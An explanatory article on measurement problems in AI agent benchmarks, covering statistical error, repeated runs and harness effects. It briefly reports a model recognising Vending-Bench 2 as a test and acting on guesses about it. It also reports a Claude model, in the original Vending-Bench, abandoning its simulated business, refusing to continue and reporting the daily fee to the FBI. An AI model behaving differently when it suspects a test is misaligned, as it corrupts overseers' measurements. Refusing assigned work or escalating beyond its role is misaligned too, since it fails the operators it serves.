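# Measurement problems in long-horizon and workplace agent benchmarks

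## What these benchmarks do and what goes into a score

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare AI systems that act through software instead of only answering questions. Workplace benchmarks model their tasks on paid work, such as fixing code, handling a refund or ordering stock, and set them in a simulated business. Many of these tasks are long-horizon, meaning they require many dependent steps, often hundreds of calls to a language model or hours of running time. A score usually appears beside the name of a model, but other factors also affect it, and much of the research on measurement in this field is about how much they contribute.

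### A sprint-management task

TheAgentCompany, created mostly by people at Carnegie Mellon University, is a benchmark set in a fictional software start-up. In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) follow an agent through one of its tasks, managing a sprint, which is a short fixed period in which a software team works through a list of jobs, or "issues".

The agent must move the unfinished issues in the firm's project tracker to the next sprint and message the colleagues responsible for them. It must then download the project's code and run a script that calculates code coverage, the share of the code that the project's tests exercise. Finally, it must write a summary report, upload it to the company's shared drive and revise it after the project manager comments. In the attempt that Xu and colleagues describe, the agent correctly moved the issues and sent the messages. It downloaded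 the code but failed to run the coverage script, and it produced no report for the manager to comment on. It earned four of the eight points, which the benchmark's formula converts into a score of 25 percent.

An agent here is a language model together with a harness, the software (sometimes called a scaffold) that supplies the model with prompts and tools, manages its memory and decides when to stop. Xu and colleagues used an open-source harness called OpenHands for most of their experiments. At each step, OpenHands sends the model the history so far and the latest observation, such as the output of a command or a text version of a web page. The model replies with an action, which may be a terminal command, Python code or a browser instruction. OpenHands carries out the action and sends back the result, and the loop repeats.

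An attempt is one try by an agent at one task. A run is one pass through a whole benchmark, or one complete simulation if the benchmark is a single long simulation. The sprint task has five checkpoints, which are intermediate milestones that each earn a set number of points. A grader, which may be a program or a language model, decides whether the agent has passed them. A program can check the project tracker to see whether the issues moved, but a language model is needed to judge whether the report is clear and complete and incorporates the manager's feedback.

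### Three benchmarks

The sprint task is one of 175 in TheAgentCompany. Of these, 69 are in software engineering, 29 in human resources and 28 in project management, and most of the others are in data science, administration or finance. Xu and colleagues used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to help choose the kinds of work, and twenty people then spent about 3,000 hours writing and checking the tasks. The firm's intranet consists of four open-source programs: GitLab for code, ownCloud for files, Plane for project tracking and RocketChat for messages. Researchers can host all four on their own machines and reset them, so every attempt begins from the same data.

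Some tasks leave out information that the agent can get only by asking a simulated colleague over RocketChat. In one, the agent fills in a US tax form and should ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. A language model writes the colleagues' replies from short profiles of each person's name, role, responsibilities and projects. Language models also help to grade 51 of the 175 tasks, while ordinary Python programs grade the rest. Xu et al. treat the simulated colleagues and the language-model graders as part of the environment, so they use one fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both, whichever model they are testing. They also caution that the tasks do not cover any occupation in full. A score of 50 percent would therefore not mean that an agent could do half of somebody's job.

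*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on customer service for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent gets a policy document and tools that read or change a database of customers, orders and reservations. A second language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to switch a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The policy forbids changes to a basic economy ticket but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent has to refuse the change, offer to cancel the ticket and propose a new one. The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal.

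A program then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages include any figures the customer needed. τ-bench gives no partial credit, so the agent must get both right. This works only if each instruction allows exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions after trial runs until they could find no ambiguity. For the shop, they ran the agent more than 40 times on each task and inspected every task it seldom or never solved. The wording of a conversation can therefore vary without changing the grade. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still pass if it breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it first.

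A company that serves millions of customers needs an agent that succeeds every time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With a single attempt, both measures equal pass@1. An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent. An agent that always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same pass@1 but a pass^8 of 80 percent.

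Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a single long simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The agent searches the web for wholesalers, orders stock by email and waits for delivery. It instructs a sub-agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. Each tool moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. In most experiments, the harness shows the model only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, so the agent has to keep notes on anything older that it will need.

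GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' emails, using web data about real firms. Equations simulate customers' purchases from the machine. GPT-4o first assigns each product a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −1.5, a drink priced 20 percent above its reference price would lose about 30 percent of its sales. The simulation then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and product variety, and adds random noise. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

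Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced this version with the one described in *Vending-Bench 2*. A run now lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and only the final bank balance counts toward the score. Business is also harder in the new version. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. But the agent has better tools for notes and reminders.

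新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (15 November 2026), a Chinese news item, gives final balances of $16,484 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. That figure did not come from a person playing through the year.

### What produces a score

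Six things could affect a score on these benchmarks: the model, the harness, the simulated people, the grader, the resource limits and chance.

- A different model may plan better or know more about the work, and so pass tasks that another model fails.
- A different harness may keep a supplier's price list in front of the model when another would have dropped it to save space.
- A simulated customer or colleague may volunteer the fact that the agent needs, or may withhold it or get it wrong.
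- A grader may reject good work or accept bad work, and a new scoring rule can reorder agents that behave exactly as before.
- A limit on time, steps, tokens or money may stop an agent shortly before it would have finished.
- Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may take a different path, and end with a different score, on a second try.

A benchmark score can reflect what a model believes about the test as well as its skill. According to 新智元, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled from the published paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and it came twelfth. Andon Labs attributes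 only part of the poor result to this caution, since the model also bargained weakly and lost track of things. Even so, a balance that depends partly on a model's guesses about the test is a doubtful guide to how it would run a shop.

The harness is easy to overlook. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists what it controls: what the model sees, how it calls tools, how its text becomes an action, whether it may retry after an error, how much of the older history is kept, and when to stop. Small design choices can matter. On TheAgentCompany's file-sharing site, a welcome message that a person would just close often blocked agents on OpenHands, which reads web pages as text. Agents on another harness, which browses visually, had less trouble with the message but got lost more often on complicated pages. Neither failure reveals much about how well the underlying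 model understands office work.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats a benchmark score as the result of a model paired with a harness. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build models of the El Niño climate cycle, likewise compares complete systems and does not claim to rank models alone. Some leaderboards now publish the details needed to interpret scores this way. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 professional tasks, shows the harness, effort setting, running time and volume of output beside each score. Its top five entries use four different harnesses, and their running times range from 61 to 177 hours, so the models did not work under equal conditions. The table does not show how many points any one condition was worth, because several conditions change from one row to the next.

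Scores also depend on a benchmark's rules and limits. The original Vending-Bench gives agents credit for unsold stock at the end of a run, but Vending-Bench 2 does not. The original also capped messages instead of days, so an agent that used many messages per simulated day had fewer days to sell.

### Why length makes measurement harder

In a long task, each step builds on the results of earlier steps, so a mistake can affect everything that follows, whereas a mistake in a question-and-answer test affects only one question. If an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row and succeeds at each with probability 0.99, it completes the task about 37 percent of the time. With a probability of 0.995, it completes the task about 61 percent of the time. The half-point difference per step would be hard to detect on a short test, but over 100 steps it raises the completion rate by 24 points. Real agents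 can notice and repair some of their errors, so this calculation overstates the effect, but it shows why a minor change in a harness or a prompt can greatly change how often an agent completes a long task.

Luck compounds in the same way. Suppose the same agent runs Vending-Bench 2 twice, and in one run the first wholesaler happens to quote a higher price. In that run, the agent buys less stock, has less to sell the following week and goes into its second negotiation with less cash. By the end of the year, the two balances may be far apart.

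Benchmarks vary greatly in length. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, which AI Engineer (2026) reproduces, lists about 10 turns for τ-bench, 75 for typical coding benchmarks and 2,000 for Vending-Bench 2. Length changes how much evidence a run supplies. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages and yields one dollar figure, whereas a test with 1,000 separate questions yields 1,000 results, among which good and bad luck largely cancel out.

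The obvious remedy is to repeat the run, but this is expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that one simulated year with GPT-6 Astra cost $810 in fees, so five runs of one model in one harness would cost about $4,000. In TheAgentCompany, the strongest agent that Xu and colleagues tested cost a little over $4 per task, or more than $700 for one pass through all 175 tasks. Testing several harnesses or several versions of the simulated colleagues multiplies the cost.

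*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that researchers usually make one attempt per task, although scores vary between runs even when the setting that controls a model's randomness is at zero. *SciExam for ENSO*, which allows each system six hours, also runs each system once, so it presents its comparisons as describing the climate models those runs produced, not each system's average performance.

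## What statistical theory says about a handful of runs

How much repeated runs help depends on where the noise in a score comes from. Averaging over more runs reduces the variation that arises when an agent passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. It doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of tasks, since the same agent would have scored higher or lower on a different but equally reasonable set.

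### The two parts of the error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool that the designers might have used. Suppose the benchmark has N tasks, the agent makes k runs, and its chance of passing task i is pᵢ. The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its long-run mean. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the value that unlimited data would give.

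One pass-or-fail attempt at task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is largest when the agent passes half the time, and zero when it always passes or always fails. Averaging k independent attempts divides the variance by k, and averaging over N tasks divides it by N as well. Chance within tasks therefore contributes mean[p(1 − p)]/(Nk) to the variance of the score. The choice of tasks contributes Var(p)/N, where Var(p) measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task. The two contributions add up:

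variance of the score = Var(p)/N + mean[p(1 − p)]/(Nk)

Only the part that comes from chance within tasks contains k, so extra runs cannot push the variance below Var(p)/N.

Suppose an agent scores 30 percent on a benchmark with 175 tasks, the size of TheAgentCompany, and that mean[p(1 − p)] is 0.10 and Var(p) is 0.11. These values are invented, but they must add up to 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, the total variance of a single pass-or-fail result with a 30 percent chance of success. With one run, the standard error is the square root of 0.21/175, or about 3.5 percentage points. Four runs reduce it by about a fifth, to 2.8 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it by less than a third, to 2.5.

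Treating the 700 results from four runs of 175 tasks as independent observations is a common mistake that makes repetition look far more effective than it is. It gives a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 2.8. Miller warns against this because four attempts at one task provide little information about how the agent would do on other tasks.

Lowering a model's temperature, which controls its randomness, does not solve the problem either. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With no randomness, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. This eliminates the variance within questions but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which averaging over repeated runs cannot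 reduce.

Whether an error bar should reflect the choice of tasks depends on what the score is for. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. Anyone who only wants to know how well a candidate has learned those questions can ignore the others that might have been asked. A company choosing an agent for its own office needs to account for the choice of tasks, because its work will not be on the benchmark. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals only on the spread between runs.

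### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Xu and colleagues published full completion scores of 30.3 percent and 26.3 percent for two agents on TheAgentCompany, a difference of seven tasks out of 175. If both agents have the variances assumed above, each made one run, and their scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −6 to +14 points, so either agent could be the better one.

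But the scores are related, because both agents faced the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes much less. A paired comparison makes use of this by subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task and then averaging the differences. The part of the variance that comes from the choice of tasks becomes

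[Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2Cov(p_A, p_B)]/N

where A and B are the two agents and the covariance, Cov, measures how far they find the same tasks easy or hard. If their chances of success have a correlation of 0.8 (another assumed value), the numerator falls from 0.22 to 0.044.

| Runs per agent | Standard error of one score | Of the difference, unpaired | Of the difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
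| 1 | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 4 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 2.5 points | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |

Even with pairing, the four-point lead is still only slightly larger than its standard error when there is one run each. But pairing makes repeated runs much more useful, because it removes most of the error from the choice of tasks. Most of the remaining error comes from chance within tasks, which more runs reduce.

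The same calculation can start from a count of wins. Suppose the better agent passed 25 tasks that the other failed, and failed 18 that the other passed, for a net lead of seven tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues) recommends McNemar's test for such comparisons. The test uses only these 43 disagreements and measures how surprising a split of 25 to 18 would be if each agent were equally likely to win each one. The test statistic is 0.84, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

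Wang measured these effects across more than 100,000 pairs of models on a range of tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the results and averaging over many answers to each problem reduces this to 2 to 4 points. Wang also finds that once results are paired, random variation in answers to the same question is usually larger than the variation between questions. This finding comes from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and it may not carry over to a year-long business simulation. A paired comparison also needs each agent's result on every task, so if a leaderboard publishes only total scores, its readers have to use the wider, unpaired error.

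### How many runs a comparison needs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* derives the number of runs that each agent needs before a comparison can reliably detect a given difference. Let σ be the run-to-run standard deviation, meaning the typical spread of one agent's scores when it repeats the same benchmark, and let δ be the true difference between the agents. The average of n runs has variance σ²/n, so the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. The difference must be large enough, relative to its standard error, to keep both false alarms and missed differences rare. Solving for n gives

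n = 2σ²(z_α/2 + z_β)²/δ²

Here z_α/2 is 1.96 if the researcher accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and z_β is 0.84 if the comparison should detect a real difference 80 percent of the time.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports a median σ of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs. To detect a difference of 2 points, the formula gives 2 × 2.25 × 7.85/4, or 9 runs per agent after rounding up. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs per agent, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

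Smaller benchmarks need more runs because each run averages over fewer tasks. In the 175-task example, σ is the square root of 0.10/175, or about 2.4 points, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 23 runs per agent. Detecting a 4-point difference, like the one between the two published scores, takes six runs.

The formula requires σ, and a few total scores give a poor estimate of it. Wang shows that the results on individual tasks give a much better one. The method calculates the variance of the repeated attempts at each task, averages these variances over the tasks, and divides by N. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, the ordinary estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual tasks.

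These run counts only help establish which agent would do better on these particular tasks if both could repeat them indefinitely. To find out which is better at that sort of work, a researcher also needs enough tasks. Miller's version of the formula includes the error from limited runs and the error from limited tasks. Under the assumptions of the 175-task example, with paired results, one run per agent can reliably detect only differences of at least 10.5 points. Four runs lower the threshold to 6.5 points and unlimited runs to 4.4, which is still more than the published gap. Miller's own example, which excludes random variation within questions, needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, and few workplace benchmarks have close to that many.

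Agent tasks are expensive to run, so some evaluators would prefer to run fewer. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed public records of completed benchmarks to see how soon a partial run would give the same verdict on a pair of agents as the full set. Huang required error rates of at most 5 percent, a fair spread across groups of tasks, and a verdict in at least three quarters of comparisons. When any lead counted as a win, 15 percent of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use, and 25 percent on τ-bench. SWE-bench Verified needed 90 percent, and even 95 percent was too little on the smaller SWE-bench Lite, so no single fraction is safe for every benchmark. The replay also treats each recorded pass or fail as final, so a partial run can match the full benchmark's verdict even when a second full run would have reversed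 it.

### When the benchmark is one long simulation

Vending-Bench has no list of tasks to average over, so the only way to measure how much its dollar score varies is to repeat the simulation. Each model's main score on Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard is an average of five runs.

For five runs whose results follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average extends 2.776/√5, or about 1.24, sample standard deviations on either side of the sample average. The multiplier 2.776 comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for how roughly five results estimate the spread. With three runs, the interval widens to about 2.5 sample standard deviations on either side.

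A handful of runs can also rank two agents in the wrong order. If one agent is truly better by half a standard deviation and each makes five runs, the weaker one will have the higher average about 21 percent of the time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports the same problem among agents run 52 times each on a single machine-learning task, where averages of three runs put the weaker agent ahead in 28 to 44 percent of comparisons.

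The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is doubtful, because long simulations sometimes collapse. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476. Backlund and Petersson report that in its shortest run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business after about 18 simulated days.

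A hypothetical agent finishes with about $10,000 in 80 percent of its runs and collapses to nothing in the rest, so its true average is $8,000. There is a 33 percent chance that none of five runs collapses. The results might then be $9,600, $9,800, $10,000, $10,200 and $10,400, which give a 95 percent confidence interval from about $9,600 to $10,400. This interval is narrow but far above the true average. A 95 percent interval should miss the true average 5 percent of the time, but for this agent it misses at least 33 percent of the time. If exactly one of the five runs collapses, the interval stretches from about $2,400 to $13,600, and its upper end is more than the agent ever earns.

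Real results can be more lopsided than this. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each model three runs of a simulated software company that starts with $1 million and lasts 500 days. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two. If the bankrupt runs count as zero, the average is $3.8 million and the usual interval runs from about −$12 million to +$20 million, even though no final balance can be negative under that count. Listing the three results and the number of bankruptcies is more informative. Even so, the bankruptcy rate is almost unknown, because two failures in three runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 99 percent.

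Chen and colleagues' main comparison uses each model's best run. A maximum tends to rise with the number of runs, so an agent with five tries has an advantage over an equally good agent with three. Minimums tend to fall with more runs, which favors agents with fewer. Backlund and Petersson point out that the one person who played their simulation had a higher worst result than any model, but played only once, while each model had five runs.

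When a benchmark uses a single simulation, the error from the choice of tasks is still present but cannot be measured. All three runs of each model in CEO-Bench used the same random seed, a number that fixes parts of the simulated world, such as the order in which market research uncovers new groups of customers. Repeated runs show how an agent copes with that company. A different seed or kind of business might favour another agent, and more runs in the same world would not reveal this.

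### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated attempts can also show how reliable an agent is, through pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). If each task's true p were known, pass@k would be the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k the mean of p^k. In practice, a researcher makes m attempts at each task, counts c successes, and works out what would happen if k of those m attempts were picked at random. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for one task are

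pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Here is a case with three tasks, five attempts at each, and k = 2:

| Task | Successes out of 5 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

The five attempts at task B form ten pairs. Both attempts failed in one pair, so pass@2 is 9/10, and both succeeded in three pairs, so pass^2 is 3/10. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.36 for pass^2. This method overestimates pass^2 on average, because a lucky count of successes raises the square by more than an equally unlucky count lowers it. The estimates also require at least k attempts per task, so five attempts cannot provide a pass^8.

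The gap between the two measures can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent in one of the two harnesses tested. Pass^k suits customer service, but pass@5 is more relevant for a programmer with a good set of tests, who can ask for five attempts and keep one that works.

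These measures also give the two parts of the error. Pass^2 is the mean of p², so pass@1 minus pass^2 is mean[p(1 − p)], and pass^2 minus the square of pass@1 is Var(p). Two attempts at every task are therefore enough to estimate both variances, which the 175-task example assumed. The agent in that example has a pass@1 of 0.30, so the assumed variances imply a pass^2 of 0.20.

### Intraclass correlation

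The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = Var(p)/(Var(p) + mean[p(1 − p)])

In the 175-task example, the ICC is 0.11/0.21, or 0.52. An ICC of 1 means the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. An ICC of 0 means every task has the same chance of success, so results differ only by chance.

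Mustahsan and colleagues applied the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure used in psychology and medicine, to GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools such as web search. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 questions at three levels of difficulty. The ICC ranged from 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest level to 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest, where about 70 percent of the variance came from chance differences between attempts at the same question.

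The estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest. They took this long partly because Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the variance between tasks from the spread of the task averages, which still includes some chance variation when each average is based on a few attempts. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, this alone would raise a two-attempt estimate from 0.56 to about 0.64, and they report 0.648. Subtracting the leftover chance variation, as the standard method does, should reduce the number of attempts needed.

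Their advice on budgets follows from the variance formula. With B attempts spread evenly over N tasks, the variance of the score is Var(p)/N + mean[p(1 − p)]/B. Since B is fixed, adding tasks always lowers the variance. In their example, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, spreading 400 attempts over 100 tasks instead of ten lowers the standard error by 68 percent. Repeating tasks makes sense when the benchmark has no new tasks left, or when the aim is to measure reliability itself.

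Mustahsan and colleagues go further and argue that a developer should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. The ICC is not a reliable enough guide to which agent is better to support that rule. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success on every task has an ICC of 0, while one that always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half has an ICC of 1, and most employers would prefer the first agent. Their results on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents, include a milder example of this problem. GPT-5 with web search scored 77 percent with an ICC of 0.50, and GPT-4o with web search scored 64 percent with an ICC of 0.74. The ICC depends on both the agent and the tasks, and it is more useful for planning an experiment than for choosing an agent.

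### What the formulas assume

These calculations all treat the tasks as independent draws. Workplace tasks often share a project, a document or a piece of software, so one weakness can make an agent fail several at once, as happened with the welcome message on TheAgentCompany's file-sharing site. If the 175 tasks came in 35 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group, the standard error of one run would rise from 3.5 to about 5.1 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error.

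The 95 percent intervals also rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this is adequate for benchmarks with thousands of items but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. For example, an agent that passes all of 20 tasks gets a standard error of zero, even though it could still fail the next one. τ-bench and TheAgentCompany are both small enough for the warning to apply.

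The environment also has to stay the same from run to run. If the company hosting a model updates it halfway through an experiment, the pᵢ change, and the measured spread reflects both that change and chance. Replacing the model that plays the customers would also change the pᵢ. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the versions of their agents and the names of their models, but could not control the hosting company's software or the load on its servers.

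Finally, the formulas assume the grader is always right. If a grader wrongly rejects one in ten good pieces of work and never accepts a bad one, an agent that really completes 30 percent of its tasks will score about 27 percent, and more runs will only narrow the error bar around that lower figure.

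## Experiments that repeat the same run

Calculating error bars requires a value for the run-to-run spread, which researchers can get only by running the same agent on the same benchmark many times. The published experiments range from ten passes through a coding benchmark to five simulated years of operating a vending machine.

### Ten passes through a coding benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, KTH Royal Institute of Technology) tested three open-weight models on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model was tested in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one its developers suggest. The study ran each of the 12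 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by at least 2.2 points in every combination and by as much as 6.0. The widest gap was for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature zero, where scores ranged from 60.6 to 66.6 percent. A developer who ran that agent twice without changing it could have mistaken the difference for an improvement of up to six points.

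The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A typical value of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that mean[p(1 − p)], the average chance variation within a task, is about 0.11, so the 0.10 assumed in the 175-task example was realistic for coding agents like these.

At temperature zero a model always picks its most probable next token, so in theory every run should be identical, but the standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and stayed the same in the other two. With only ten runs each, an increase from 0.7 to 1.2 points could be luck, so it is unclear whether temperature zero makes agents noisier, though it clearly does not make them repeatable. Computers round when they do arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding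 difference can change which one the model picks.

Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero to get a less noisy score may be testing a weaker agent than the one people use.

### How two runs come apart

A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so one different word changes the probabilities of all the words that follow. In nano-agent, two DeepSWE-preview attempts first differed at a median of token 5 at the suggested temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. At both temperatures, attempts usually diverged within the first 1 percent of their text.

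Bjarnason and colleagues trace one such split in two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature zero. The task was to change the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites, so that a program could loop over its pages directly. The model's reasoning was identical in both attempts until token 94. In the first attempt, it then planned to search for the class and searched a single file. It found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. In the second, it planned to check the Django source code and searched a whole directory. It looked at more of the code, found the right place and passed.

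A single pair of attempts isn't enough to show that the wording caused the difference in outcome. The failed attempt reached the right file, and another attempt with the same opening might have completed the task. A researcher could test this by restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates.

Repeated runs of the same task almost always diverge early, but most of these differences do not affect the result. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved about 49 percent of tasks in all five attempts and about 24 percent in none, so nearly three quarters of the tasks had the same result every time. Early divergence changes the score only on the remaining tasks, which the agent passes in some attempts and fails in others.

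### Collapses in Vending-Bench

When a run averages 500 results, its total varies in a fairly regular way across repeats. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the ten totals were consistent with a normal distribution, though ten values are too few for a strong test. Results from a single long simulation are much less regular.

In the first Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson tested models that developers have long since replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher average than OpenAI's o3-mini ($2,218 versus $906.86) but made money in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four of five. Sonnet's worst run was $476.

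In Sonnet's shortest run, the model mistook orders in transit for delivered goods. When an agent orders stock, it receives an email with an expected arrival date, but the goods may arrive after the agent's morning check that day. The sub-agent therefore found nothing in the storeroom to put in the machine and reported an error. The agent also misread the rules, believing that the business would end after ten days without sales rather than ten days of unpaid fees.

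The agent wrote to executives asking for help and then announced that the business had closed. When the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The harness kept prompting it to continue, but it repeatedly replied that there was no business to run. Checking the storeroom again later in the day would have solved the original problem.

The worst o3-mini run began with the same mistake about a delivery. The model later started describing its tool calls in text instead of making them, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. However, a run can partly recover from a collapse. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245, realized more than 800 messages later that its goods had arrived, and then made some sales.

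Agents may fail because their memory fills up. To test this, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's 30,000-token window became full with the average day on which its sales stopped. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. The correlation between the two days across nine models was 0.167, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so nine models are too few to rule out a real link. Some models stopped selling long before their windows filled, however, so a full window isn't necessary for a collapse.

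*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) separated the number of steps from the length of the text in a more controlled way. Nine mostly older models carried out sequences of 2 to 32 operations, such as updates to account balances. They performed the same operations either with their full history or with a shortened history and a summary of the current state. Success fell faster with the shortened history, so long text is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. The result also suggests that cutting old messages, as the Vending-Bench harness does, can itself reduce success.

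### The spread among 2026 models

The later Vending-Bench 2 results contain much less detail about individual runs. Andon Labs publishes an average and a ± figure for each model, but not the balances from the five runs, the worst run or the number of bankruptcies. The leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra at $15,515 ± $1,074, Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± $2,094, and GPT-5.6 Terra at $7,343 ± $373. It doesn't define the ± figure, which could be the standard deviation of the five runs or the standard error of their average.

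A standard deviation from five runs is √5, or about 2.2, times the standard error. If the figures are standard errors, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, which isn't significant at the 5 percent level with so few runs. If they are standard deviations, the lead is 4.1 times the standard error of the difference and very unlikely to be due to chance. Andon Labs labels its error bars as standard errors on *Blueprint-Bench 2*, its test of turning apartment photographs into floor plans. If it does the same here, the top two entries in this ranking are not clearly separated.

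In September 2026, Andon Labs reported six more runs for each of three new models but gave only the averages. Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, which Andon Labs highlighted as the first time a Grok model had overtaken the newest Claude Opus. If both models vary about as much between runs as GPT-6 Astra, this gap is not statistically significant under either reading of the ± figure.

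### Ten models on tasks of four lengths

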